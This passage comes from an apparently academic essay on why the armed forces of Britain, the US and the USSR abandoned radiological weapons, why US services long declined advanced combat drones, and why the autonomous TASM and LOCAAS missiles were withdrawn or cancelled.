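Britain's case is the best documented of the five, and Egypt's is the worst. British defence officials kept asking about the weapon, and government scientists kept advising against it. In November 1953 the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ruled that "no effort should be devoted in this country" to developing it, and a defence research committee reaffirmed the ruling in 1955. In Egypt, President Nasser certainly wanted unconventional weapons in the early 1960s and hired many German specialists to develop them. But the evidence for a radiological project rests largely on Israeli claims and on Otto Joklik, a self-proclaimed arms merchant who was probably working for Israeli intelligence. He was linked to a plan for radiological artillery shells, but American intelligence doubted his story. Nobody has shown that Egypt had a weapon to decline, so its case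 cannot count as a refusal.

### A weapon no better than mustard gas

The British files are the strongest evidence that armed forces rejected the weapon because it was not useful enough. William Marley, a physicist at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, wrote secret assessments in 1949 and 1951. He concluded that chemical weapons could also deny ground to an enemy, force an evacuation and spread fear, and that they were far easier to use. His director, John Cockcroft, judged radioactive dust "about as effective as mustard gas", which by then was one of the weaker weapons in Britain's chemical arsenal. When the War Office and the Air Ministry raised the subject again in 1952, they consulted Marley and dropped it.

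In Britain, the soldiers were curious about the weapon and the scientists rejected it, which King points out is the reverse of the familiar picture of inventive civilians and conservative soldiers. He thinks the scientists' scepticism was one of the main reasons Britain never went as far with the weapon as the United States, where Oppenheimer and other prominent scientists had supported the work.

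The Americans had much of the same information but at first read it differently. In January 1951, eleven months before Marley's second report, an American military brief suggested that radiological weapons might prove more valuable than chemical ones. The weapon's weakness was therefore not obvious to everyone at the time. The American programme then had two more years and much more money, but its results did not justify this optimism. In 1955 British experts noted that the United States was still not ready to use the weapon if war broke out.

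Three governments that chose weapons in very different ways therefore gave up on radiological weapons within about five years of each other. This seems to be strong evidence that they were poor weapons, although the three decisions were not independent. The British relied heavily on American research, and the Soviet programme began and ended partly because of what the Americans were doing. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists the three programmes among abandoned technologies, but they show less restraint than that might suggest, because none of the three governments believed it was giving up much.

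### Substitutes and sponsors

Radiological weapons also had to compete with nuclear weapons. Bidgood draws on a theory, which Horowitz helped to develop, that treats weapons of mass destruction rather like competing goods. A state may work on several kinds at the same time, but it loses interest in the others once it has nuclear weapons. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, and the Chiefs of Staff made their ruling thirteen months later. They thought radiological work would interfere with more important projects, especially the bomb. In *Death Dust*, an interview with Kaplan about their article, Meyer, Bidgood and Potter said that the American programme also had to compete for production capacity, and that the government gave priority to material for bombs.

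Iraq never had nuclear weapons, so they cannot explain why it gave up radiological ones. Potter and colleagues also say that Egypt's project ended for reasons unrelated to progress towards a nuclear weapon. Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, so the comparison that persuaded Marley may have applied there too, but the Iraqi account does not mention it.

Armed forces often keep two weapons that do similar jobs, even when one is better, if each has a group of officers whose careers depend on it. The radiological weapon had no such group. By 1953 its only committed sponsor was the Chemical Corps, which already had another weapon that could deny ground to an enemy and could carry on with its main business without the new programme. In this respect the radiological weapon was the reverse of the TDR-1, which had the support of the head of the Navy but of few officers below him.

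The Soviet case suggests that senior supporters can prolong a weapons programme. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, the year the American radiological test programme ended, so by then it too had a far more powerful alternative. Yet its radiological programme lasted another five years, until its senior supporters had gone. Their protection is a plausible reason for the difference, but so is the Soviet belief that the Americans were more committed to radiological weapons than they were.

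Rivalry could have prolonged the American programme as well. If Washington had known about the Soviet tests, the Chemical Corps would have had a much better answer to questions about military need. Bidgood raises this possibility and says nobody knows how it would have turned out. British experience suggests that a warning might not have been enough to keep the programme going. In April 1955 British intelligence reported that Soviet manuals gave considerable attention to radioactive contamination and its deliberate use. British planners thought they could detect and counter such an attack, so they worked on defences and did not reconsider building the weapon.

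The documents also support cost as a reason in both Britain and the United States. But both governments were spending enormous sums on nuclear weapons in the same years and could have paid for radiological weapons if an influential service had insisted, so the objection was that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Moral objections and fear of publicity

There is much less evidence that moral objections were decisive. Bidgood found only a limited debate among the Americans. Opponents called the weapon insidious and compared it to poison gas. Supporters replied that an army could warn people to leave before it contaminated an area, and American planners intended to do this by dropping leaflets. She thinks the debate stayed limited because no armed force got close enough to having the weapon to discuss how it would use it.

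According to King, Marley's 1949 report in Britain stressed the moral and political drawbacks of radiological weapons as well as the military ones. These concerns may have made it easier for the Chiefs of Staff to refuse the weapons, but the recorded reasons for their 1953 ruling were that chemical weapons were better and that other projects needed the resources. King also lists public aversion among the causes, but by his own account the British public knew very little about radioactive fallout until the mid-1950s, after the ruling.

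Bidgood also raises the possibility that military planners prefer weapons that resemble ordinary bombs and bullets. This would be a case of professional culture, much like the pilots' dislike of missiles. It is plausible, but she does not cite a planner who said so.

American officials worried about publicity, but they responded with secrecy. A memorandum prepared for President Truman in 1949 warned of "an adverse public reaction" if people learned of the tests too early. That August the president of the University of Utah pointed out that prospectors with Geiger counters were searching most of the state for uranium and might come across the test site. Hamilton and the Chemical Corps then proposed announcing the tests, hoping that an announcement would attract less attention than an accidental discovery. Defense Department officials refused, and the programme remained formally secret until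 1974.

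## Unmanned combat aircraft in the US Air Force and Navy

The US Air Force kept much of its early drone work secret, which helped give it a reputation for ignoring drones. In the popular story, the pilots who run the Air Force kept drones out for decades to protect their jobs, until the wars after 2001 and an angry defence secretary forced them to give in.

The Air Force had been investing in unmanned aircraft since the early 1960s and had practical reasons for most of its refusals, though pilots did affect how quickly it took to drones and how it treated the people who flew them. The idea that the services declined a weapon they could have had fits fast, stealthy drones meant to attack well-defended targets better than it fits drones in general. The Air Force gave up one of these, the X-45, in 2006. The Navy put its own, the X-47B, into storage in 2015 and then chose to develop an unmanned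 tanker. Meanwhile both services bought slower drones that could survive only where the enemy had few air defenses.

### The complaint against the pilots

The Air Force's career rules gave drone crews good reason to feel like outsiders. Only "rated" officers, who are qualified to fly, can command a unit that has aircraft, and fighter pilots have held most of the top posts since the Vietnam War. Two former commanders of drone wings, Scott Campbell and Houston Cantwell, told Grant that some generals sent damaging messages by implying that flying a drone was easy and giving fighter pilots the impression that leading a drone unit would set back their careers.

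Drone crews tried to win respect by imitating other pilots. Crews of the Predator, a slow surveillance drone that the Air Force later armed with missiles, and the Reaper, its larger successor, paid small fines if they called their ground control station anything but a "cockpit". Cantwell thought these drones took about ten years, until 2012, to gain credibility.

Some of the hostility had a practical cause. Over Afghanistan and Iraq, fighter pilots had to fly around zones reserved for Predators, although their commanders judged them on how fast they reached a target. Coordinating with a drone's crew could also be slow. Attitudes improved as the Air Force worked out these problems and created a separate career field for people who flew only drones. Grant found that acceptance grew once officers from that field began to reach senior rank, much as Rosen's theory of promotion paths predicts.

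Robert Gates, who ran the CIA before he became defence secretary, was the pilots' best-known critic. In 2008 he complained that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to share the cost of an unmanned aircraft with the CIA. He also wanted the Air Force to let enlisted personnel fly drones, as the Army always had, and saw its insistence on officers as a habit it needed to break.

In June 2008 Gates removed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff, its senior officer. In a footnote, Grant gives failures in handling nuclear weapons as the main reason, and "Atomic Errors" is also the cause given in the New York Times headline he cites. Frustration over drones and new fighters came second. The dismissals are therefore poor evidence that anyone lost his job over drones, though people sometimes treat them as punishment for resisting drones, and Grant's introduction encourages that reading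 by linking them to a change in drone policy. The new leaders still had good reason to take drones seriously, because Gates had publicly demanded more help for the wars less than seven weeks earlier.

Grant also thinks Gates put too much weight on culture. The Air Force did not want to be left with a large fleet of Predators that would be useless against an enemy with decent air defences. Two of its chiefs of staff, Ronald Fogleman and John Jumper, both fighter pilots, had fought for control of the Predator and pushed to arm it. The Army controlled the first Predators over Bosnia in the 1990s, so this may be another instance of the Air Force embracing an awkward machine to keep it from a rival. Grant still agrees with Gates that the Air Force moved more slowly than the wars required and that civilian leaders had to intervene.

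### Thirty years of secret drones

*Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), a history of the service's drone programmes up to 2000, makes the fullest case against the popular story. Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, was advising the chief of staff when the study appeared, and the Air Force Association founded the institute that published it. He therefore had some interest in defending the service, but much of his evidence comes from declassified documents that few people had seen.

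The government hid most of the money in the intelligence budget. In 1961 the Kennedy administration set up the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to manage spy satellites and aircraft, and even the NRO's name was secret until 1992. According to Ehrhard, intelligence agencies paid for more than 40 percent of all American investment in drones between about 1960 and 2000, twice as much as the next largest contributor. Because the Air Force helped develop all the major intelligence drones and operated them, he argues that the Air Force had a part in more than 60 percent of the national effort.

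The most successful result was the Lightning Bug, a jet drone with cameras, developed from a flying target. The Air Force launched it from a transport plane in flight. Crews used Lightning Bugs to probe China's air defences and flew thousands of missions over Southeast Asia. During the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, bad weather forced the Air Force to rely almost entirely on drones to see what its bombs had hit. Ehrhard doubts that the drones saved as many pilots as enthusiasts suppose, because the Air Force would not have sent crewed reconnaissance planes to many of those places. This makes the drone look more useful, since it brought back pictures that nobody else could get.

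The D-21, a more extravagant project, was supposed to fly over China's nuclear sites, eject its reconnaissance pod for recovery and crash into the ocean. It was tested at up to four times the speed of sound, but one test ended in a fatal accident, and all four operational missions failed.

In the 1980s the NRO and the Air Force began a stealthy reconnaissance drone called the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System. Its estimated price rose above $500 million per aircraft. According to Grant, the Air Force pulled out in December 1992, after the command that sponsored it was broken up. The preface to Ehrhard's study instead blames cuts by Congress, and suggests that Gates had this drone in mind when he complained about 1992. If so, it was a bad example, because any service might refuse an aircraft at that price, whoever ran it.

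Ehrhard gives several reasons why so much investment led to so little. Designers lacked a cheap, reliable way for a drone to determine its exact position, which mattered more without a pilot to recognise landmarks. Drones also had to compete with improving satellites, fast crewed aircraft such as the SR-71, which took excellent photographs, and missiles that could strike from a distance. Air traffic rules and arms control agreements were further obstacles. Grant reports that by 1979 the Air Force had put all its air-launched drones into storage, although tests had shown that one of them could carry out strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare. Budgets were shrinking, and the service preferred to keep its cruise missiles, anti-radar missiles and strike aircraft.

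Ehrhard also found that drones never gained lasting support in the operational forces. He calls the NRO a "rich uncle" because its money paid for experiments that the Air Force might not have risked alone. That money also let the drones' supporters avoid having to win over the rest of the service. When the money and secrecy ended, few officers had careers that depended on drones. In 1991 the Air Force had no drones in operation.

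Ehrhard's history disproves the claim that the Air Force ignored drones. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of the popular story, that pilots were happy to experiment with drones but would not give them a permanent place. Only one type reached operational service in the decades he describes. Pilots may also be partly responsible for the lack of a constituency for drones, since they controlled the commands and promotions that might have created one. Ehrhard's best evidence against this version is that rivalry between the Air Force's bomber and fighter commands encouraged new prototypes, and that powerful chiefs of staff backed them in the early 1970s.

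### The X-45 and the joint programme

The Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, DARPA, started the X-45 programme in 1997 to find out whether an affordable unmanned aircraft could be capable of attacking air defences within about ten years. In March 1999 it gave Boeing a $110 million contract to build two demonstrators. Grant follows the project in detail and treats it as the Air Force's attempt to build the most advanced kind of drone.

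The X-45A looked like a small B-2 bomber. It could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself, although a person could take over. It had room for up to eight small bombs, and one transport plane could carry six X-45As. The first flight, in May 2002, lasted 14 minutes, and the two demonstrators made 64 flights in all.

In 2000 the Air Force planned to start developing an operational version of the aircraft in 2007 and have it in the field by 2011. Over the next two years it changed the requirements and schedule three times. It asked for longer range and the ability to jam enemy electronics and respond to air defences that appeared during a mission, but brought the delivery date forward to 2007.

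Congress's auditors, the GAO, had considered all 15 technologies on which the aircraft depended low-risk on the original schedule. After the changes, it rated one high-risk, twelve medium-risk and two low-risk. Grant notes that the changes coincided with the new Bush administration's enthusiasm for a technological leap in warfare, so the drone's supporters may have harmed it as much as its opponents did.

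On 31 December 2002 the office of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, merged the X-45 with the Navy's X-47 to save money. The Air Force wanted an aircraft to destroy air defences, while the Navy wanted one that could fly from a carrier, watch an area for a long time and attack if necessary. The joint aircraft had to be larger to serve both. In October 2004 Boeing received $767 million to build three prototypes of the X-45C, which would carry 4,500 pounds of weapons and have a combat radius of more than 1,200 miles. Congress cut the joint programme's funding in 2005 because it thought the two services' needs had not been properly coordinated.

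By then the Air Force's own leaders had doubts. General Jumper, an early supporter of the X-45, pointed out that it could not dogfight and said he wanted something beyond "being a novelty". In its 2006 defence review, Rumsfeld's department ended the joint programme and told the Air Force to work on a new long-range bomber and the Navy to develop an unmanned carrier aircraft with greater range. The Air Force cancelled the X-45C contract that year, before the first prototype was due to fly.

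Rumsfeld's department made the formal decision, but the Air Force seems to have welcomed it. The service had expensive plans for F-22 and F-35 fighters, tankers and rescue aircraft, and no urgent need for the drone. In 1996 the GAO had judged that foreign air defences posed no serious threat to American air power, and in 2006 Pentagon planners still did not expect a pressing need for such aircraft until around 2025. Arms control does not explain the decision, because a Pentagon review had certified in December 2000 that the demonstrator would not break any of the three relevant treaties.

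The X-45 was also some way from being a usable weapon. Boeing's programme manager said in 2003 that it was in an "adolescent phase" and rated its autonomy at one or two out of ten. Other Boeing representatives blamed "operator resistance", but they were trying to sell the aircraft. The Air Force's 2004 statement to Congress is better evidence of its preferences. In it, the Air Force said very little about drones and presented the F-22 and F-35 as the answer to moving targets.

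Grant considers it plausible that the Air Force left the X-45 programme to continue the work in secret. The service has since acknowledged, in very limited terms, two stealthy drones, the RQ-170 and RQ-180. The "R" in both names stands for reconnaissance, so they do not show that the Air Force secretly acquired an attack drone, but they make it hard to be sure how much it refused.

### The X-47B and the choice of a tanker

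The Navy continued alone and did much better in its trials. In August 2007 it gave Northrop Grumman a six-year, $635.8 million contract to show that an unmanned combat aircraft could operate from a carrier. The company built the X-47B, a tailless jet about 38 feet long and 62 feet across, which first flew in February 2011.

In May 2013 an X-47B took off by catapult from the carrier George H.W. Bush, and in July it made an arrested landing on the same ship. On a later flight it detected a fault in its navigation system and diverted by itself to an airfield in Virginia. In August 2014 it shared a carrier's landing pattern with crewed aircraft and kept to the Navy's standard interval of 90 seconds between launches and recoveries. In April 2015 it became the first drone to refuel in the air autonomously. The Navy moved its two X-47Bs into storage that July.

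Grant puts the Navy's investment in the whole programme at more than $1.4 billion, but elsewhere he reports that the Navy had spent $4.04 billion on the X-47 by September 2004. The larger figure probably refers to the joint programme with the Air Force and may include planned spending, so $1.4 billion is the safer estimate.

These tests showed that a drone could work safely around a carrier, which many people had considered the hardest part, but not that it could find and attack a defended target. The first X-47B lacked its stealth coating and some of its mission equipment because the Navy wanted to concentrate on the carrier trials.

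The Navy had planned to turn this work into an operational aircraft through a separate programme. In June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the committee of senior officers that approves what the services may buy, endorsed a carrier drone for surveillance and strike. The Navy wanted it to operate against strong air defences. In December 2012 the council changed the requirement to an aircraft mainly for surveillance in areas where the enemy could not threaten it. The Navy paid four companies $15 million each for preliminary designs in 2013, then repeatedly postponed the competition to build the aircraft.

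Both sides of the dispute over the drone's purpose included officers and civilians. Admiral James Winnefeld, who chaired the council, preferred the surveillance aircraft because it would be cheaper and available sooner. The Navy's head of acquisition, a civilian, agreed with him, as did its aviation requirements staff. The navy secretary, the Navy's senior admiral, the deputy defence secretary and leading members of the armed services committees in Congress disagreed. Senator John McCain wrote to the defence secretary in March 2015 to insist that the first operational aircraft be able to strike in defended airspace. Congress doubled the programme's budget for 2016 to encourage this.

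In the 2017 budget, Congress and the Pentagon moved all the money for the Navy's surveillance and strike drone to an unmanned tanker. Boeing later won the contract to build it as the MQ-25 Stingray. Both sides could accept a tanker because it would use much of the technology from the earlier work and would help crewed fighters fly farther instead of competing with them for missions.

Posen expected civilian intervention to overcome military reluctance, but here powerful civilians and the Navy's top officer could not get the aircraft they wanted.

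A strike drone also faced practical objections. A carrier has little room for another type of aircraft with its own spare parts and specialists, and every drone on board would displace something else. Money was tight, and the Navy had committed to buying Super Hornet and F-35 fighters. The people Grant interviewed disagreed about how much pilots' attitudes mattered. Captain Edward McCabe, who had flown patrol planes, said naval aviators fought the drone until it went away. Another officer said that pilots are graded on every carrier landing and take great pride in it, so a machine that could land itself threatened their standing.

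Captain Michael Wallace, a former carrier air wing commander, disagreed. He remembered pilots being excited about the technology but seeing no convincing plan for using it. They had welcomed video from Air Force Predators and Reapers in their cockpits, and he thought they would gladly let a drone take on the most dangerous air defences. Wallace knew carrier pilots better than McCabe did, although he had more reason to defend them. His account fits the long argument over requirements, which would have been unnecessary if the Navy had known what the aircraft was for.

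### Grant's ten programmes

The X-45 and X-47B are two of the ten cases in Grant's dissertation. He chose five programmes from each service and sorted them by how advanced the aircraft was. For each one, he used documents and interviews to trace how the service reached its decision, then compared the roles of practical need, institutional support and culture.

| Programme | Service | Level | Main purpose | Outcome by 2015 |
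|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkStar | Air Force | High | Stealthy reconnaissance | Rejected |
| X-45 | Air Force | High | Attacks on air defences | Rejected |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | Medium | High-altitude surveillance | Weakly adopted |
| Reaper | Air Force | Medium | Surveillance and strike | Strongly adopted |
| Predator | Air Force | Low | Surveillance, later strike | Weakly adopted |
| X-47 | Navy | High | Carrier strike demonstration | Rejected |
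| Carrier surveillance and strike drone | Navy | High | Surveillance and strike | Rejected |
| Fire Scout | Navy | Medium | Unmanned helicopter for ships | Slowly adopted |
| Maritime Global Hawk and Triton | Navy | Medium | Ocean surveillance | Very weakly adopted at first |
| Pioneer | Navy | Low | Surveillance | Weakly adopted |

The services rejected the four most advanced drones and adopted the other six to some degree. Every adopted drone had fairly mature technology, as well as the usefulness and steady funding that Grant stresses. Culture mainly affected how fast and how fully a service adopted a drone.

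By itself, the pattern in the table also fits the popular story, because the X-45 and the Navy's strike drones were the most likely to take work from fighter pilots. DarkStar is an exception, because it was an unarmed reconnaissance drone that posed no direct threat to fighter pilots, yet the Pentagon cancelled it in January 1999. It looks like an ordinary technical failure, since it had crashed on its second flight and its price had reached $13.7 million against a limit of $10 million.

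Price alone cannot explain which programs continued, either. Global Hawk had the same $10 million target price as DarkStar, but by early 2015 the Pentagon put its cost at $123 million per aircraft. The Air Force bought it anyway because it worked and commanders wanted the surveillance.

Grant's emphasis on usefulness has a weakness. He first hypothesized that a service adopts an advanced drone when it faces a threat it cannot otherwise handle, but he found "threat" too narrow and widened it to include any gap or problem. The broader claim is much harder to disprove, because almost any drone a service bought can be said to have solved some problem. A service's leaders also decide which gaps matter. The Air Force kept developing new fighters and bombers even when no serious threat required them, but it demanded a pressing need before it would pay for an advanced drone.

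He also gave institutions more weight than the short version of his findings suggests. He judged that budgets, requirements and relations between offices had the strongest influence in normal times, and that only a crisis could reliably overcome them. In one of his examples, when the services had money to protect pilots, they tended to spend it on improving crewed aircraft, even though drones keep pilots out of danger.

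### Beliefs, identity and people who sell ideas

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald instead offer an explanation that stresses beliefs about war and technology, the services' identities, and policy entrepreneurs (people who promote an idea inside government until somebody acts on it). The Hoover essay similarly emphasizes identity.

Their approach helps explain how a service comes to regard one gap as urgent and another as tolerable, which Grant's does not explain. Rumsfeld's department believed that warfare was going through a technological revolution, which partly explains why the X-45 received so much money when no enemy made it necessary. The Navy's choice of a tanker also makes sense if its aviators saw the crewed fighter as the centre of their profession.

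The carrier drone is a harder case for the theory's claim about policy entrepreneurs. Ehrhard and Robert Work wrote a long argument for a stealthy, long-range carrier drone, and Work later became deputy defence secretary. Few advocates reach a better position, yet the Navy still did not build the aircraft. Perhaps the service's identity was too strong for them, but the theory could have explained their success just as easily. Testing it properly would require specifying beforehand when an advocate would be expected to overcome a service's identity.

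### The drone wingmen of 2026

In June 2026, twenty years after it cancelled the X-45C, the Air Force ordered unmanned combat jets into production. These Collaborative Combat Aircraft are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, to extend the fighters' reach and help them find and attack targets. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service announced production contracts for General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, four months ahead of schedule. Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, reports that the first FQ-44 from Anduril's Ohio factory appeared on 27 July.

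The planned numbers have grown quickly. In March 2026 officials were reconsidering an earlier plan for 100 aircraft by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. The June contracts came with a goal of more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said he wanted at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Going from the end-of-decade goal to 500 would mean more than tripling the fleet in about two years.

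Each aircraft was supposed to cost about $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35, and officials say the cost is coming in lower. At $30 million each, 500 would cost about $15 billion. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to begin buying them in 2027. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* puts the whole programme's request for that year at $1.431 billion, up from $891 million in 2026.

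The Air Force has tried to avoid depending on one company's software. It buys the software that flies the mission separately from the aircraft, and both must follow a government-owned design standard. Six companies can compete, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its crews a useful combat ability, which ought to reduce the risk of another aircraft that flies well but has no clear role.

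The Air Force has not entirely escaped the problem of changing requirements, which badly damaged the X-45 program. Tirpak (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*, reported that officials thought they might need another year to decide what they wanted from the drones. Meink was leaning towards a simpler and cheaper second version. This time, however, the service has ordered a first version while it debates the next.

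The order reverses much of the 2006 refusal. The Air Force is again paying for unmanned jets to fight in defended airspace, and Meink expects them to fly many of the missions that crewed fighters fly today. The main reasons for the original refusal have weakened. The service now worries about war in the Indo-Pacific against an enemy with strong air defences, and it has aircraft it considers ready for mass production. This supports Grant's view that a recognised gap and mature technology matter most.

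The reversal is incomplete, though, because the Air Force has not accepted that drones should replace its crewed fighters. The drones are wingmen and a pilot still leads the formation, so Schneider and Macdonald's emphasis on identity fits the new programme too. A shortage of money would test the two explanations better if it forced the Air Force to choose between more drones and more crewed fighters. The decision would show whether the Air Force had changed its mind about pilots or only accepted drones as a way to equip them better.

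The drones may also be getting support that earlier ones lacked. An Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada is working out how to use them, and Air Combat Command's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* lists an exercise the unit completed in California in spring 2026. The Air Force also plans to form independent squadrons for the drones, according to a Defense News report summarised by AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' institute. Officers in those squadrons would have their own commands to compete for and their own aircraft to defend from budget cuts.

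## Missiles that search for their own targets

The crews of the TDR-1 and DASH chose every target themselves, but two later American weapons could find targets on their own. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which the US Navy carried from 1982 to 1994, could search an area of sea and attack a ship it found. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying munition that the Air Force tested around 2000, did much the same with vehicles on land. Both were autonomous weapons, because nobody had to approve the target after launch. The Navy never fired the TASM in combat, and the Air Force never put LOCAAS into service.

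In both cases, officials worried that the weapon would hit the wrong target. That worry explains the fate of LOCAAS better than that of the TASM, which the Navy kept for twelve years despite its doubts and gave up only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### A ship that moves during the flight

Soviet ships carried missiles that could reach 250 miles, while early versions of the Harpoon, the U.S. Navy's first anti-ship missile, reached about 60. According to Holland's *Outlaw Shark*, this gap led Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the Tomahawk project, to fit a better engine that raised the missile's planned range from 140 miles to over 300 nautical miles. A large warship's own sensors reached only about 30.

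A longer flight gives the target more time to move. The Tomahawk flew at three-quarters of the speed of sound, or roughly 500 knots, so it took half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. A ship steaming at 30 knots travels 15 nautical miles in that time, so if the people firing do not know its course, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. A Harpoon flying 60 nautical miles at the same speed would arrive in about seven minutes, when the circle would cover only about 40 square nautical miles.

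The reported position is also out of date at launch. If it is already 20 minutes old, the ship will have had 50 minutes to move by the time the missile arrives, and the circle grows to nearly 2,000 square miles. This is the worst case, since planners often had an estimate of the ship's course and could aim ahead of it.

The TASM flew to the ship's estimated position, and if its radar detected nothing there, it flew a search pattern designed to cover the area the ship could have reached. Locke took the idea from the American scout bombers at the Battle of Midway. In a test in December 1976, a missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target, searched for another 173 and found the ship 240 miles from the launch point. Searching used up fuel, and Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) estimates that it cut the missile's useful range from 450 nautical miles to about 250.

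A bigger search area also contains more ships uninvolved in the war. If there were one merchant ship for every 200 square miles, the smaller circle would contain three or four and the larger one about ten. Naval Gazing describes a receiver on the missile that detected the intended target's type of radar, but it could help only if the target's radar was on. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, the TASM could not accurately tell enemy ships from merchant ships in its path.

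### The network that was supposed to fix it

The Navy tried to shrink the circle by getting fresher information to the ship that would fire. In 1976 Congress gave it a year to produce a plan for targeting the missile or lose the programme's funding, according to Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark*. In an experiment called Outlaw Shark, computers combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and other distant sensors into tracks that a ship or submarine could use. In one exercise a submarine received data only six minutes after the detection.

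That was unusually good. In the exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s, reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive and came at most twice an hour. The sensors also missed some other ships near the target, so a planner could not reliably steer the missile's search away from them.

Some of the resistance to a better system came from inside the Navy. Aviators feared that satellite data would weaken the case for patrol aircraft, and the offices that funded ships and submarines feared they would have to pay for the system. In the second half of the 1980s an improved satellite system began to report every ship on the surface, including neutral ones, within seconds. But by the time the fleet had all the receivers it needed, the Soviets were sending far fewer warships to distant waters and the Navy had converted most of its Tomahawks to attack targets on land.

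### Why the Navy withdrew the TASM

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He was not confident that the target would still be where the Navy thought it was when the missile arrived, and he did not want to waste an expensive missile on empty sea when he might have to fight again the next day. Scharre's account suggests that the danger to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but that a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire in anything less.

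Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation in which 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships. The other 61 presumably hit nothing. The Navy wanted 90 percent to hit the intended ship, and only 12 percent did. Half hit some enemy ship, which would have been a respectable result against the whole Soviet fleet, but in a limited crisis the eight hits on neutral ships could have been a disaster.

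These doubts do not explain the timing very well. The Navy removed all TASMs from its warships in 1994, according to CSIS's *Tomahawk*, a profile by a Washington research centre. By then officers had been worrying about the missile for a decade, and targeting information had become much better. Meanwhile, the Soviet fleet had ceased to be a serious threat, and the land-attack Tomahawk had become famous. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 297 launches in the Gulf War of 1991, and presidents ordered more strikes on Iraq in January and June 1993. By converting its TASMs to land-attack missiles, the Navy could replace a weapon that had few likely targets with one that presidents kept asking for.

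The two explanations are connected, because the Soviet collapse removed the prospect of the one war in which commanders would probably have accepted the risk to merchant ships. If the Soviet fleet had remained a threat, the Navy would probably have kept the missile.

In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, Filipoff calls the arguments for removing the TASM "ill-conceived". He points out that even if the Navy could not aim the missile at its full range, the missile could still have hit ships well beyond the Harpoon's reach, and that a war with the Soviet Union could have involved fighting in crowded waters such as the Mediterranean and the Baltic. He thinks the real obstacle was doctrine, which left it to carrier aircraft to sink ships. The Navy seems to have bought only about 600 TASMs, roughly one for every ten Harpoons.

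Engel gives older evidence for this in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*. He reports that in the early 1970s the Harpoon's developers limited its range to win the support of carrier aviators, who saw the missile as a threat to their missions. He also quotes a judgement that the carrier admirals did not want the TASM for the same reason. But the TASM entered service in 1982 despite their opposition, which therefore better explains why the Navy bought so few than why it removed the missile twelve years later.

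### LOCAAS and the hidden launcher

Targets on land can hide as well as move. In *Time-Critical Targeting*, Marzolf describes an Air Force too slow to hit targets that appeared briefly and then hid again. LOCAAS was meant to find missile launchers that did this, along with tanks and other vehicles.

The Air Force began the research in 1990 with an unpowered version. In its third and last flight, a light aircraft released the weapon about a mile from the targets, and it picked out a Scud ballistic missile launcher from an array of tank targets, as Warwick reported in Flight International. The weapon carried no warhead, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit. The test was encouraging but easy, since the weapon had little ground to search.

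The powered version had a small jet engine and could fly for 30 minutes. A laser radar scanned the ground, and software compared what it detected with a library of approved targets. The software also set the warhead to strike as a long rod, a slug or a spray of fragments, depending on how hard the target was. Four missiles would fit in a standard dispenser dropped from an aircraft, and the programme manager thought the Air Force could have the weapon in service by 2007.

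A programme description published by the Federation of American Scientists gives the LOCAAS a search area of 33 square nautical miles, or about 44 square miles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives 62 square miles at a distance of up to 70 miles. The figures may assume different flight distances, since a missile that used less fuel on the way could search for longer.

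Even 62 square miles is a small area to search for a moving target. In a later test, a LOCAAS took about 15 minutes to fly 40 nautical miles. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 miles an hour could go 10 miles, so it might be anywhere within a circle of 314 square miles. Hills and a shortage of roads would usually rule out much of that area.

The more ground a missile searches, the more likely it is to mistake something else for a target. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing slide *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* listed advanced recognition software as a requirement for limiting false alarms. If the software mistook, on average, one object per 100 square miles for a launcher, a LOCAAS that searched 62 square miles would have a nearly one-in-two chance of coming across at least one such object.

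### The operator and the data link

A person who could see what the weapon had found might catch these mistakes. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* says the Air Force had made LOCAAS its top priority for new munitions, but that the programme's future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop". Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System* says a data link would keep an operator involved, especially against moving targets.

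Lockheed Martin tested this arrangement in Florida on 21 October 2005. The weapon searched an area and reported the targets it identified, and the company said it was successfully redirected in flight. The Air Force supplied the operator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed counted five successful LOCAAS flights in all, one with a live warhead.

*Army of None* says that the Pentagon cancelled LOCAAS during development but gives no reason. Work, the former deputy defence secretary, writes that the Pentagon's leaders thought the risk of the weapon hitting the wrong target was too high, especially when it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have given the enemy something new to attack and raised the price of a munition whose main attraction was that it was cheap.

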